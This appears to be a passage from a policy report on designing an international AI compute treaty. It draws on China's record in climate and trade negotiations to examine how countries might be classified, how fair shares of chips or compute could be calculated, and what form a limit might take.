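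Other countries had done much the same. Under pressure from the first Trump administration in 2019, South Korea said it would seek no special treatment in future negotiations but would keep its developing-country status. Brazil made a similar promise in return for American support for its OECD application, and kept its existing privileges. Keeping developing-country status while forgoing future special treatment is therefore an established compromise in trade diplomacy.

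The talks that brought China into the WTO in 2001 are more useful to a drafter because China accepted actual obligations. The United States refused to let China call itself a developing country, and the talks stalled. In 1996 the European Union stopped insisting on a general answer about China's status and proposed to settle its terms sector by sector. China then kept exemptions in some areas and accepted more extensive obligations in others, including industrial subsidies, intellectual property and transparency. Van Schaik and colleagues credit the European approach with persuading China to compromise, but add that the stalemate ended only after the attacks of 11 September 2001 brought the United States and China closer.

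The climate talks give their argument only partial support. At the 2024 conference in Baku, China at first refused to contribute money for poorer countries, and its envoy accused the West of trying to separate it from the Global South. It later allowed some of its indirect lending to count alongside developed countries' finance, provided that the text described this as voluntary and left its status unchanged. It has also written emission targets into its own Paris pledges. In each case China agreed to do more but refused to make it an obligation. It has defended its freedom from obligation more consistently than any other benefit, and has not yet accepted a binding climate duty of the kind Annex I countries carried under Kyoto.

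The developing-country label also has practical uses for China, so it is hard to treat as pure principle. It keeps China in the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries in UN talks, for which China and India often speak. Support within the bloc is weakening. In Baku, Nigeria's environment minister said that China and India could not be in the same category as African countries and should contribute, and Colombia's environment minister called the categories of developed and developing countries obsolete.

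### What the World Court said about changing status

The Paris Agreement has no annexes. It still refers to developed and developing countries but defines neither term, which Rajamani describes as a deliberate ambiguity that lets each state choose its own description. The agreement also added a phrase about "different national circumstances" to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. That phrase entered the negotiations in 2014, shortly after a joint US-China statement. The United States took it to mean that a country's category could change, while China and India argued that it changed nothing of substance.

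The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, addressed the dispute in an advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. Rajamani, an Oxford law professor who was counsel for the Pacific state of Vanuatu in the case, finds that the judges settled two old arguments. They held that differentiation should take account of states' historical and current emissions as well as their present capabilities, which supports China's argument against the United States. They also held that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static" but depends on its current circumstances, which undermines any claim to permanent status.

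The judges described a spectrum of states, with developed countries at one end, the least developed at the other, and states that have progressed considerably since 1992 in between. Some of the states in between now emit a great deal and have the means to act. This description closely fits China, though the judges did not name it.

Judge Xue Hanqin, the Court's Chinese member, objected to the middle group, in which she counted 110 developing states. She argued that, without "specific and credible criteria", the group had no basis in the treaties. Rajamani agrees that the Court gave no criteria, but replies that the climate treaties don't give any for the other categories either. Xue wrote as an independent judge, so her opinion is not a Chinese government position. She does identify the weakness of letting a country's status change without a rule, which is that somebody still has to decide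 when it has changed.

The opinion alone is unlikely to change China's position. Advisory opinions are not binding, and the Court held that the principle guides the interpretation of existing rules without creating new obligations. Under the Paris Agreement, each country still decides whether it belongs in the middle group and what it should do as a result. In a compute negotiation, the opinion would be a useful argument against permanent categories, but it would not be authoritative because it concerns climate and environmental law.

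### Sorting countries for a compute cap

The published compute treaties set one training ceiling for every country, so sorting countries would matter mainly for the treaties' other duties, such as who reports every large data centre, who admits inspectors most often, who pays, and how many chips each country may hold. "Heavier" and "lighter" in the table refer to these other duties. None of the countries listed has declared a status for a compute treaty, so the self-declaration entries are inferred from each country's conduct elsewhere.

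| Sorting rule | United States | China | India | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the 1992 annexes | Heavier | Lighter | Lighter | Lighter |
| New list of countries with leading AI developers | Heavier | Heavier | Open to bargaining | Open to bargaining |
| Self-declaration | Heavier | Lighter | Lighter | Lighter |
| World Bank high-income threshold | Heavier | Close to the line | Lighter | Heavier |
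| Frontier AI chips per person | Heavier | Lighter | Lighter | Depends on chips installed |
| Has trained a model above 10^24 FLOP | Heavier | Heavier | Probably lighter | Heavier for the United Arab Emirates |

Copying the climate treaty's annexes would give the worst result. It would group Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates with India, though they are far richer, and Greece and Portugal with the United States. Letting countries declare their own status would probably produce nearly the same result. The UN biodiversity convention also relies on self-declaration, and van Schaik and colleagues found that even Liechtenstein does not count as a developed country under it. Only the Czech Republic, Monaco and Slovenia have volunteered to be classed as developed.

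Washington would be very unlikely to accept either rule, because both would put its main competitor in the group with lighter duties. This is an inference, supported by the Byrd-Hagel vote, Bush's letter and the 2023 House bill. The objection would be stronger for AI than it was for emissions. In 1997 senators feared losing factories to China, but the United States could lose its lead in a technology with military uses if China had a laxer compute limit.

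Different numerical tests would group countries very differently. By the chip count cited earlier, China has about 0.8 frontier AI chips per thousand people, against a world average of about 2.5, so a per-person test would give the world's second AI power lighter duties. Washington would presumably reject that too. A test based on income per person would give the Gulf states heavier duties, but it would place China close to the line, and income is a poor measure of a country's ability to train a dangerous model.

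China would probably object more to how a treaty classified it than to the duties themselves. It has publicly rejected American attempts to reclassify it, and van Schaik and colleagues note that it does not regard the World Bank's income groups as decisive. One can infer that China would refuse a compute treaty that listed it among "developed countries" or automatically moved it to a higher category when it crossed the World Bank's threshold, though no official Chinese statement on compute says so.

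A test based on how much compute a country's developers have already used to train a model avoids labeling countries as developed or developing. DeepSeek-V3 exceeds 10^24 FLOP, so a threshold at that level would put China in the same group as the United States. It would also include the United Arab Emirates. Falcon 180B, which a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual approximation. Few people would rank the Emirates with the two leading AI powers, so a drafter might combine this test with a minimum number of chips.

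The WTO and Baku cases suggest that China might accept heavier duties on that basis if the treaty stated that nothing in it affected any party's status as a developing country. China could still object that export controls have kept its chip holdings small. Both possibilities are inferences, and China's response remains uncertain. India might be harder to persuade once its developers crossed the threshold. Van Schaik and colleagues cite research on the WTO which found that India resisted changes to both its status and its practice, while China resisted on some issues and gave way on others.

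From the start, the treaty needs a rule for graduating countries to heavier duties. If moving a country required an amendment or that country's later consent, the first list would probably last as long as the climate annexes have. The treaty could instead have an agreed body recalculate each country's position every two years, say, and move countries automatically when they crossed the threshold. China would then consent once, to a rule that applied equally to India and the Gulf states, and no foreign government would have the power to reclassify it. The threshold would also need regular revision, because better algorithms would let a country train increasingly capable models while staying below 10^24 FLOP and keeping its lighter duties.

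## Choosing a measure of fair shares

A treaty needs a measure of fair shares if it caps the world's stock of AI chips or the total compute used in a year, because a larger share for one country leaves less for the others. It does not need one if it only bans training runs above a certain size, such as 10^24 FLOP, because every country may train up to that limit. In the climate talks, Chinese officials and scholars argued for two measures of fair shares, equal shares per person and historical responsibility, and the scholars calculated how many tonnes of emissions each country would get.

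### Four yardsticks and two formulas

Grandfathering gives each country a share in proportion to its use when the treaty begins, so it favours whoever is ahead. Equal shares per person favour populous countries. Historical responsibility deducts what a country has already used from its share. Ability to pay puts more of the cost on richer countries, but it does not directly settle how many tonnes a country may emit or how many chips it may have.

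Negotiators can combine these yardsticks. The Greenhouse Development Rights framework, published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation, combines historical responsibility with ability to pay. It assigns about a third of the global climate burden to the United States and a quarter to the European Union. Larger developing countries with a sizeable consuming class receive more than they pay but still have to contribute. *Global Climate Policy Architecture and Political Feasibility* (Bosetti and Frankel, 2009) likewise uses formulas to set emission targets for individual countries.

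A simple blend of current use and population is:

A = C × [(1 − w) × current share + w × population share]

A is the country's allocation, C is the total the treaty allows, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. At w = 0 the rule is pure grandfathering, and at w = 1 every country gets the same amount per person. A treaty can raise w over time, so that countries start from their present shares and converge on equal amounts per person.

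Historical responsibility needs a cumulative budget:

A = population share × (past use + future budget) − own past use

This formula adds what all countries have already used to what they may still use, divides the total among them in proportion to population, and subtracts each country's past use from its share. A country with a negative result has used more than its share and would have to buy allowances from others before using any more.

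### The Chinese case for a larger share of emissions

China's special envoy on climate change, Yu Qingtai, put the claim bluntly before and after the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009. *Understanding China's changing engagement in global climate governance* (Yang, 2022) quotes him as saying that China would never accept that its people should enjoy only "one third, one fourth or even one fifth" of the rights of people in developed countries. In 2010 he said that China "cannot blindly accept that protecting the climate is humanity's common interest".

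At Copenhagen, Premier Wen Jiabao combined the per-person and historical arguments. He said it was unjustified to set targets for developing countries without regard to past emissions, emissions per person and levels of development. He also described developing countries' emissions as mainly "survival emissions", unlike those from affluent consumption. The philosopher Henry Shue had similarly distinguished subsistence emissions from luxury emissions in the early 1990s.

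Chinese scholars turned these arguments into numbers. Ding, Duan and colleagues (2009), in *Control of atmospheric CO2 concentration by 2050*, set out to supply figures for the Copenhagen talks. Ding Zhongli is a geologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. His team assumed that governments would keep carbon dioxide in the air below 470 parts per million until 2050. From this they calculated that people could still emit about 348 billion tonnes of carbon from fossil fuels between 2006 and 2050. (A tonne of carbon makes about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide.)

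They then gave every country a quota going back to 1900. For each year up to 2005, the quota was the country's population multiplied by the world's average emissions per person in that year. For each later year, it was 1.19 tonnes of carbon per person, based on 2005 populations. Subtracting a country's actual emissions from its quota gave the amount it had left.

| Country | Quota, 1900–2050 | Emitted, 1900–2005 | Left for 2006–2050 |
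|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.6 | 85.9 | −54.3 |
| China | 135.6 | 25.7 | 109.9 |
| India | 107.0 | 7.8 | 99.3 |

*Billions of tonnes of carbon, from Ding and colleagues' 2009 calculation.*

On these figures, the United States had used up its quota by 1963, and China was entitled to nearly a third of the world's remaining emissions. Even so, the team put China among the countries that had to slow the growth of their emissions. It projected that China would exceed its allowance by 17 billion tonnes.

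Pan Jiahua and his colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences reached a similar result with a shorter calculation. Pan and Chen's *Towards a global climate regime* gave everyone 2.33 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from 1900 to 2050, multiplied this by each country's population in a base year, and adjusted the result for climate, geography and natural resources. China's budget came to 452 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, of which it had used about 89 billion. That left roughly 365 billion tonnes, compared with about 403 billion in Ding's calculation when converted to the same units.

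The overdrawn countries could not realistically stop emitting, so Pan's group proposed that they buy unused allowances. *Balancing the carbon budget*, which Pan, Chen and Li wrote during the Copenhagen talks, suggested a low, voluntary payment of $5 a tonne for excess emissions before 1990, when emitters did not know the harm they were doing. For excess emissions from 1990 to 2004, payment would be compulsory, at $10 a tonne. The plan used equality to decide who paid whom, but it left actual emissions very unequal. After the transfers, an American could still emit 7.63 tonnes a year, while people in the countries that sold allowances would average 1.61.

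The proposal closest to the government came from the Development Research Centre of the State Council, which advises China's cabinet. In *Greenhouse gas emissions reduction* (2016), first published in Chinese in 2009, its project team complained that the Kyoto Protocol gave developing countries little incentive to take part and that major emerging emitters saw some of its proposed successors as unfair. Yu et al. (2015) class the centre's scheme, like those of Ding and Pan, as a claim to equal cumulative emissions per person.

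None of these schemes was a government demand. Pan and several experts from Brazil, India and South Africa later argued jointly for fair shares in *Equitable access to sustainable development* (Winkler, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2011), which carried a disclaimer that the views were not those of their governments. In the speeches that Yang quotes, Wen and Yu relied on the same premises as the scholars but did not ask for a numerical budget.

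### How the scholars treated rival measures

A drafter may learn more from the scholars' objections to other people's formulas than from the scholars' own proposals. Ding, Duan and colleagues (2010) examined seven plans, most of them from rich countries or international bodies, in *On the major proposals for carbon emission reduction and some related issues*. They calculated that developed countries would receive 2.3 to 6.7 times the emissions allowance per person of developing countries up to 2050.

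They described percentage cuts as a trap. Under one plan, which they attributed to the UN's climate science panel, industrialised countries would cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent by 2020 and by 80 to 95 per cent by 2050. The limit on carbon dioxide in the air also fixed total world emissions, so developing countries would get only what was left after rich countries had taken their reduced but still large share. This was true even though the plan sounded generous to developing countries because it set them no fixed targets. They estimated that China's part of the remainder would run out between 2019 and 2021.

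Ding's team also rejected gradual convergence. The Danish researcher Bent Sørensen had proposed equalizing emissions per person by about 2100. From 2006 to 2050, his plan would give each American 179 tonnes of carbon and each Chinese person 32, because the high emitters would keep most of their advantage for decades. A compute treaty that raised w slowly from zero would be open to the same objection.

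Ding and colleagues did not hold strictly to their own rule. Equal cumulative shares gave China about 90 billion tonnes of carbon under a limit of 450 parts per million, and about 110 billion under a limit of 470. Yet they concluded that China could claim 110 to 130 billion tonnes under either limit, because their projections showed that it would need that much. This was one group of scientists, but a negotiator should expect a fair-share formula to set the minimum of a Chinese claim.

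### What China's growth did to the claim

The per-person argument favoured China only while its emissions per person were low. In 2005 they were slightly below the 1.19 tonnes of carbon a year that Ding's team allotted to each person for the following decades. China now emits nearly a third of the world's carbon dioxide with about 17 per cent of its people, so dividing present emissions equally per person would require China to make deep cuts.

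The historical argument has lasted longer but is weakening too. Ding and colleagues found that Americans emitted 19 times as much per person as Chinese people between 1900 and 2005. Dividing each country's total emissions since 1850 by its present population now gives a ratio of about six. China is also quickly using up its allowance under Pan's budget. Pan and Chen calculated that the allowance would run out by 2050 if China's emissions peaked in 2030 at 55 per cent above the 2005 level, but emissions have roughly doubled since 2005. China has emitted around 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since then, which leaves some 160 billion of the original budget, or about 13 years of emissions at the present rate.

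Later studies with tighter temperature limits produce harsher results. The preprint *Interpretation of equity principles* finds that China, the United States, Canada, Russia and the European Union would exceed their fair remaining budgets even with the deepest feasible cuts. Virtually all of those budgets are already negative. India's remaining budget is about ten times what it would emit under its own deepest cuts. Indian critics have noticed the difference, and Down To Earth's *Carbon budget target 2030* estimated that China would take 33 per cent of the world's remaining budget in one decade.

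Chinese officials kept arguing from historical emissions after the figures had begun to shift against China. In late 2014 Beijing Review quoted Gao Feng, a Chinese climate negotiator, as saying that developed countries' unrestrained past emissions were the main cause of the problem. He also cited meat consumption as proof that China was still a developing country, with each city dweller eating about 60 kilograms a year, compared with 120 in developed countries. But Yang notes that China's joint statement with the United States that November gave less weight to historical responsibility. In the statement, China also agreed to a date for its emissions to peak.

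China's position on compute today looks more like its position on carbon in the 1990s. Its share of the world's frontier AI chips is about a third of its share of the world's population, so both of the measures it favored in climate talks would again entitle it to more than it has.

### Dividing compute between two countries

Suppose a treaty covers only the United States and China, with populations of 0.34 and 1.41 billion, and the United States has five times as much compute as China. The United States then has 83 per cent of the current compute and 19 per cent of the population. With a cap of 100 units and w = 0.5, it gets 100 × (0.5 × 0.833 + 0.5 × 0.194), or about 51 units, and China gets 49.

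For the cumulative budget, suppose that the United States has used 160 units in the past and China 40, and that the treaty allows 300 more, for a total of 500. The American share by population is 97, so the United States has already exceeded its share by 63. China's share is 403, of which it has 363 left. That is 63 more than the whole future budget, and China could use or sell this surplus only if the United States paid to cover its deficit.

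The 5:1 split matches the 2025 supercomputer data cited earlier, but Epoch AI's newer chip count suggests a wider gap. If the United States holds three-quarters of those chips, the same as its share of supercomputer performance, it has about 15 million to China's 1.12 million, or roughly 13.5:1. The table also uses that ratio to divide the 200 units of past use, for lack of a better estimate of each country's cumulative compute.

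| Rule | United States : China at 5:1 | United States : China at 13.5:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Current use (w = 0) | 83 : 17 | 93 : 7 |
| Half current use, half population (w = 0.5) | 51 : 49 | 56 : 44 |
| Equal per person (w = 1) | 19 : 81 | 19 : 81 |
| Cumulative budget of 300 | −63 : 363 | −89 : 389 |

The choice of w matters far more than the quality of the chip data. Moving from the old split to the new one changes the middle row by five units, while moving from w = 0 to w = 1 reduces the United States' share by at least 64 units. Counting compute by user also has a modest effect. If the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad were counted toward China's total, each as one chip, the split would be 88:12 at w = 0 and 54:46 at w = 0.5.

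The cumulative result depends heavily on the size of the future budget. With 3,000 units instead of 300, the United States would no longer be overdrawn. It would get about 462 units, or 15 per cent of the budget, compared with its 19 per cent share of the population. AI compute has grown so fast that this difference matters. If annual use doubles every year, each year's use exceeds all earlier use combined, and past use soon hardly affects the division. A strict cap would stop that growth and keep past use large relative to future use, so China gains most from the historical claim under the strictest treaties.

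### Whether the climate arguments fit compute

China has not publicly asked for a per-person or cumulative share of compute. Its stance in the climate talks suggests that it might, but its case for one would be weaker than it was for carbon.

The case for per-person emission shares rested largely on need. People burn fuel to cook, keep warm and build houses, and in 2009 poor countries had few affordable substitutes. Nobody needs a frontier training run in that sense. One trained model can also serve millions of people in many countries, so a country does not need its own training run the way it needs its own power grid. This objection to per-person shares is weaker if the cap applies to chips, because hospitals and factories also use chips to run existing models. A treaty could exempt this use or set chip quotas well above what it requires.

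Historical responsibility fits compute even less well. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so American emissions in 1950 reduced the amount that China could safely emit in 2050. The formula accounts for this by subtracting past use. A training run in 2023 occupied chips for a few months and then left them free for other work, so it did not reduce the compute available for a later run in Beijing.

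China could answer that the leaders instead used up the time in which training was still safe. Their research improved algorithms, and better algorithms are one reason a cap would now have to be low. On this view, the countries that advanced AI fastest made the cap necessary and should give up more under it. China has not made this argument, which would also count against Chinese laboratories that have published influential work on making training cheaper.

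The scholars' replies to two objections apply more easily to AI. Some Western writers had argued that past emitters did not know they were doing harm, and that people alive today should not answer for their ancestors. Ding and colleagues replied that scientists had recognised the warming effect for about a century, and that people in rich countries still enjoyed the roads and buildings those emissions had made possible. AI companies have a weaker claim to ignorance than past emitters, because they did most of their large training runs after researchers had publicly warned of the dangers. They also still profit from the results, which is a reason to share money or models but does not show that anyone else has lost room to train.

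Users abroad also benefit from American models, which further weakens the claim that the United States consumed the compute for itself. Ding's team conceded a similar point about carbon in their 2009 paper, writing that rich countries had caused some of their extra emissions while inventing technologies that later helped everyone, and so had some reason to ask for a starting date after 1900. China can reply that it benefits less than most countries, since leading American companies do not offer their models there.

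A Chinese argument about trade could even help the United States. Pan and Chen pointed out that goods made for export caused about 30 per cent of China's emissions, and Wen spoke at Copenhagen of "international transfer emissions". Both implied that consumers abroad bore part of the responsibility. By the same reasoning, a treaty should count compute that serves users in India or Brazil toward those countries' totals, which would reduce the American total.

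India is the greatest difficulty for China. If India's 1.46 billion people are included, a cap of 100 divided equally per person gives the United States 11 units, China 44 and India 45. At w = 0.5, with the 5:1 split and India's present compute treated as negligible, the shares are 47, 30 and 23. Compared with the two-country case, the United States loses about 4 units and China 18. India would also have a better historical claim than China, because it has trained far fewer large models. A Chinese negotiator who demanded equal shares per person would therefore be making a rival's case, to China's disadvantage.

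### The right to develop

China's strongest reply to these objections is that a limit on compute would restrict its right to develop. The scholars' whole case on carbon rested on the same argument. Ding and colleagues described emission rights as development rights and as part of basic human rights. In support, they found that cumulative emissions per person rose with income per person, and that developed countries had gone through periods of very rapid growth in emissions. In Japan, emissions per person rose by an average of 12 per cent a year between 1960 and 1970. If no country had become rich without burning a great deal of fuel, a low quota would keep poor countries poor.

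Nobody has shown the same for frontier training. A country can raise productivity using models that others have trained, and it can download capable open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. For most developing countries, the right to develop therefore supports a claim to use AI and to own enough chips to run it, but gives little support to a claim to train above a safety limit.

China can reasonably argue that it needs the means to build its own models, and it has a stronger case than most countries because it cannot rely on others for access. The United States already restricts the chips it may buy, and a country that depends on foreign models can lose them in a political dispute. Even then, the right has limits that Chinese scholars themselves accepted, since every one of their carbon budgets began with a fixed world total and required China to stay within its share.

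The official wording on AI also differs from the scholars' wording on carbon, and the difference affects the formula. Pan and Chen wrote that equality meant equality "between individuals, not between nations", whereas the Chinese government's 2023 initiative claimed an equal right to develop AI for every country, whatever its size. Taken literally as a rule for dividing chips, that would give China the same quota as Iceland, which Beijing surely does not intend. But it suits a claim to the same rights as the United States, and such a claim would not take India's population into account.

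China seems more likely to ask for parity with the United States than for a share based on population. In the two-country formula, parity requires a w of about 0.52 with the 5:1 split and 0.59 with the newer one. If the cap equalled the roughly 16 million chips that the two countries may now hold, each would be allowed about 8 million. The United States would probably refuse, because it would have to retire nearly half of its stock while China could increase its own sevenfold under a treaty meant to restrain AI.

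Parity at a lower level would be easier to reconcile with safety. If each country could hold 2 million chips, China could still add to its stock, but the combined total would fall by three-quarters. The American cut would be even larger, and China's extra allowance would be of little use unless it could make or buy the chips.

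## Choosing the form of the limit: fixed cap, national pledge, intensity target or peaking date

A limit's form, as well as its size, determines how tightly it binds. A fixed cap sets a quantity that a country may not exceed. An intensity target limits the ratio of that quantity to something else, usually economic output. A peaking date commits a country to stop increasing the quantity by a certain year. Negotiators can write any of these into a treaty, or each country can write its own as a national pledge. Since 2009 China has promised an intensity target, a peaking date and a cut from a peak of unknown size, all in pledges it wrote itself, but it has never accepted a treaty cap on its carbon dioxide emissions.

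### The 2009 intensity pledge

Shortly before the Copenhagen climate conference, China promised to cut its carbon intensity, the carbon dioxide it emits per unit of GDP, by 40 to 45 per cent from the 2005 level by 2020. According to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, this was China's first international pledge to limit its carbon dioxide emissions. It set no limit on the total, which depends on economic growth as well as intensity:

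E₁ / E₀ = (1 + g)ⁿ × (1 − c)

E₀ and E₁ are emissions at the start and end, g is the annual growth rate of the economy, n is the number of years and c is the cut in intensity. An economy that grows by 8 per cent a year for 15 years ends up 3.17 times as large. A 45 per cent cut in intensity leaves 0.55 of the original emissions per unit of output, so emissions rise by about 74 per cent (3.17 × 0.55 ≈ 1.74). Keeping them level would require cutting intensity by about 68 per cent.

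The results closely matched this arithmetic. According to official figures, China's carbon intensity in 2020 was 48.4 per cent below its 2005 level, a larger cut than it had pledged. But the economy had grown to about 3.3 times its 2005 size, so the same figures imply that emissions rose by about 70 per cent.

An intensity target lets a developing country promise to limit emissions without risking growth, because the permitted total rises if the economy grows faster than expected. That suited China's claim to a right to develop, but it also meant that other countries could not know how much China would emit even if it kept its word.

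### The 2014 announcement and the Paris design

In November 2014 Xi and President Barack Obama jointly announced their countries' climate goals in Beijing. The United States intended to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from the 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, with best efforts to peak earlier, and aimed to get about 20 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030.

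Readers could calculate from the American goal how many tonnes the United States meant to emit in 2025, because the baseline was already known, whereas the Chinese goal had a date but no quantity. The two governments had in effect differentiated their duties without using annexes or agreeing on whether China was a developed or developing country.

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 extended this method to every country. Negotiators at Kyoto had bargained over each industrialised country's target and written it into the treaty. Under Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement, each country prepares its own NDC, submits it and pursues domestic measures to achieve it. A country that takes those steps does not break the agreement just by missing its target.

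The next two paragraphs of the article preserve some differentiation. Under Article 4.3, each new pledge is to go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition" and its common but differentiated responsibilities. Article 4.4 states that developed countries should keep taking the lead with absolute, economy-wide targets, and encourages developing countries to move towards such targets over time. The final draft used "shall" for developed countries, but American negotiators insisted on "should" because a binding target might have required the Senate's approval.

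Article 4.4 therefore lets developing countries use looser forms of target for a while, but it sets no deadline for them to switch. China has nonetheless moved in the direction the article encourages. Its first Paris pledge, submitted in June 2015, combined a peak in carbon dioxide emissions around 2030 with a cut in carbon intensity of 60 to 65 per cent below 2005 levels by 2030. In September 2020 Xi changed "around" 2030 to "before" 2030 and promised carbon neutrality, removing as much carbon dioxide as China emits, before 2060. That December he raised the intensity target to more than 65 per cent. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2021) notes that China made the peaking and neutrality dates official in its UN submission shortly before the Glasgow climate conference. In that submission, China stressed that it was acting "not at others' request but on China's own initiative".

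In September 2025 Xi announced that China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035, while "striving to do better". Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the pledge describes it as China's first promise of an absolute limit. Developed countries are supposed to adopt economy-wide targets of this kind, and China did so without giving up its developing-country status.

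### How China has done

China has beaten its easier targets by a wide margin, but its 2030 intensity target is proving harder to meet. In 2020 it promised to have more than 1,200 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2030, and it had 1,800 gigawatts by the end of 2025.

Patel's (2026) Carbon Brief *Q&A* on the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 shows how much the measured fall in carbon intensity depends on how emissions are counted. The government reported a fall of 17.7 per cent between 2021 and 2025, just short of its 18 per cent target. Lauri Myllyvirta of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air had calculated a fall of only 12 per cent. He told Patel that the difference probably came from an "opportunistic" change of method, which added emissions from industrial processes such as cement and chemical production.

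The change lets China come very close to its 2030 pledge on paper without making the cut it originally needed. The 48.4 per cent cut by 2020 left intensity at 0.516 of its 2005 level, and CREA's 12 per cent brings that down to about 0.45. China would then need a further cut of 23 per cent to reach 0.35, the level the pledge implies. The new plan requires 17 per cent, which would leave intensity about 62 per cent below 2005. With the government's 17.7 per cent instead of CREA's 12, the same calculation gives a reduction of almost exactly 65 per cent.

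The 17 per cent target is binding on officials within China but does not cap total emissions. Patel reports that policymakers had said they would introduce such a cap alongside the intensity target during the new plan period. The plan gives no figure or date for one. Liu (2026), in a *Q&A*, found no major new targets in the separate climate plan of July 2026. Myllyvirta estimates that the 17 per cent target leaves room for emissions to rise by 3 to 6 per cent over five years. Enerdata, in *China's 15th five-year plan aims to cut carbon intensity by 17%*, assumes economic growth of 4 to 4.5 per cent a year, which would allow a rise of 1 to 3 per cent by the formula above.

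China's emissions record is better than its plan requires. In *China's quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid*, Myllyvirta (2026) estimates that carbon dioxide emissions fell by 3.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 and by 0.5 per cent over the first nine months. They have been flat or falling since March 2024. The Strait of Hormuz crisis caused part of the latest drop by reducing oil use, but solar, wind and nuclear generation also grew by more than twice as much as electricity demand. China's emissions may already have peaked, though Beijing has not declared a peak.

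| Announced | Form | Commitment | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Intensity | 40–45% below 2005 by 2020 | Exceeded, at 48.4% on official figures; emissions rose by about 70% |
| 2014 | Peaking date | Carbon dioxide to peak around 2030 ("before 2030" since 2020) | Flat or falling since March 2024; no declared peak |
| 2015 | Intensity | 60–65% below 2005 by 2030 (more than 65% since 2020) | Lower bound within reach; more than 65% doubtful |
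| 2020 | Net zero | Carbon neutrality before 2060 | Too early to judge |
| 2025 | Cut from peak | All greenhouse gases 7–10% below peak by 2035 | Baseline still unknown |

### Why the height of the peak matters

A promise to peak by a certain date does not limit emissions before that date. According to Scientific American's *Can China’s Emissions Plan Change the World’s Climate Future?*, China accounted for 90 per cent of the growth in the world's carbon dioxide emissions between 2015 and 2025. All of that growth was compatible with its Paris pledge.

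The 2035 target adds a further problem, because China will measure the cut from a peak that it has yet to identify. Suppose a country emits 100 units when it makes such a pledge. If emissions never rise above that, a cut of 7 to 10 per cent takes them to between 90 and 93. If the country first lets them rise to 110, the same percentages take them to between 99 and 102, so it could keep its pledge and still emit more than when it made the pledge.

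Myllyvirta sees room for growth in the five-year plan, and that growth would have a smaller effect of the same kind. If all greenhouse gases rose by 3 to 6 per cent before falling, the 2035 target would require emissions to be only about 1 to 7 per cent below their present level. Carbon dioxide figures alone are not enough to determine the baseline, because other gases made up about 19 per cent of China's greenhouse gas emissions in 2021.

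There is no sign that Beijing has deliberately raised emissions to get a higher baseline, and burning extra coal to do so would be expensive. But leaving the peak undeclared does benefit China, because its emissions can rise again without breaking the pledge. Kate Logan of the Asia Society told Axios, in *China offers sign of climate diplomacy's new landscape* (2025), that Beijing could show it meant to do better by acknowledging an early peak and sticking to it. John Podesta, who negotiated the 2014 deal for Obama, accused China of raising "under-promising to a new art form" and thought it could cut emissions by 30 per cent by 2035.

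Podesta's complaint fits China's wind and solar targets better than its record on intensity. Patel notes that analysts in 2021 had expected China to beat its 18 per cent intensity target, but on CREA's figures it fell short by a third. China makes pledges that it expects to meet comfortably, but it cannot always predict how hard they will be to meet.

### Compute per unit of what?

China has not said which form of compute limit it would prefer, so any view of its preferences is an inference from its climate pledges. Those pledges suggest it would propose an intensity target again, though a target based on GDP would work very differently for compute than for emissions.

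An intensity target allowed China's carbon emissions to keep rising because its economy grew faster than its emissions. AI compute, however, grows far faster than any economy. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If China promised to hold compute per unit of GDP steady, it could add only 4 or 5 per cent more compute a year, which is close to a freeze. It could instead promise to slow the rise in the ratio, but it could easily choose a rate too high to limit compute at all.

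Tying compute to GDP would also reopen the dispute over fair shares. If the United States and China each had the same amount of compute per dollar of output, the United States would get about 61 per cent of their combined total with GDP measured at market exchange rates. China would get about 57 per cent if negotiators adjusted GDP for local prices, as economists often do when comparing living standards.

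A country's total AI compute is a more sensible denominator. The treaty would limit the share used for training and research and leave the rest for running existing models. Ordinary use of AI could then grow freely, which answers part of the claim to a right to develop. But if total compute grows 2.5-fold each year, the share for training must fall by 60 per cent every year to keep training compute level. Halving the share over two years would let training compute triple.

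Even a well-chosen ratio would not limit the largest training run. A country could meet it by closing many small projects and putting the rest of its allowance into one enormous model. An intensity target could slow the growth of an AI industry, but it could not replace a ceiling on individual runs.

### A peaking date for compute

With growth this fast, a peaking date would constrain very little. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, countries that promised in late 2026 to peak four years later could by then be buying 39 times as much computing power a year. If they then cut their purchases by 10 per cent, they would still be buying 35 times as much as they do now. Each year of delay would multiply the peak by 2.5, whereas a year's delay in peaking carbon emissions usually adds a few per cent at most.

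The incentive to build before the date would also be stronger than it was for emissions. A country gains nothing from extra carbon dioxide itself, but extra chips are valuable whether or not they raise its baseline. Companies would have a commercial reason to order early, and governments would have reason to let them because the extra chips could raise the country's baseline under the treaty.

China may not benefit from a peaking date. A peak without a stated level favours whichever country can grow fastest before the deadline, which was China for carbon but is probably the United States for compute. Epoch AI's projection implies that capacity at Huawei's Horinger campus will grow by about three-quarters between November 2026 and early 2028, well below the worldwide rate. This suggests that China would find a peaking date less attractive for compute than it did for carbon, unless it expected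 export controls to end or its own chipmakers to catch up.

A peaking date could also apply to the size of training runs, so that after 2030 nobody could train a model larger than the largest that already exists. Countries would then face no limit while the danger was growing, and the most reckless developer would set the permanent ceiling for everyone. A drafter who needs a peaking date to win political agreement should state the maximum level in the same clause.

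### Pledges that countries write for themselves

Pledges that countries write themselves can help with a problem that builds up gradually, like climate change, because a country that emits more than it promised can make up the difference later. They are a poor fit for a cap on training compute, because a single training run above the cap could defeat its purpose.

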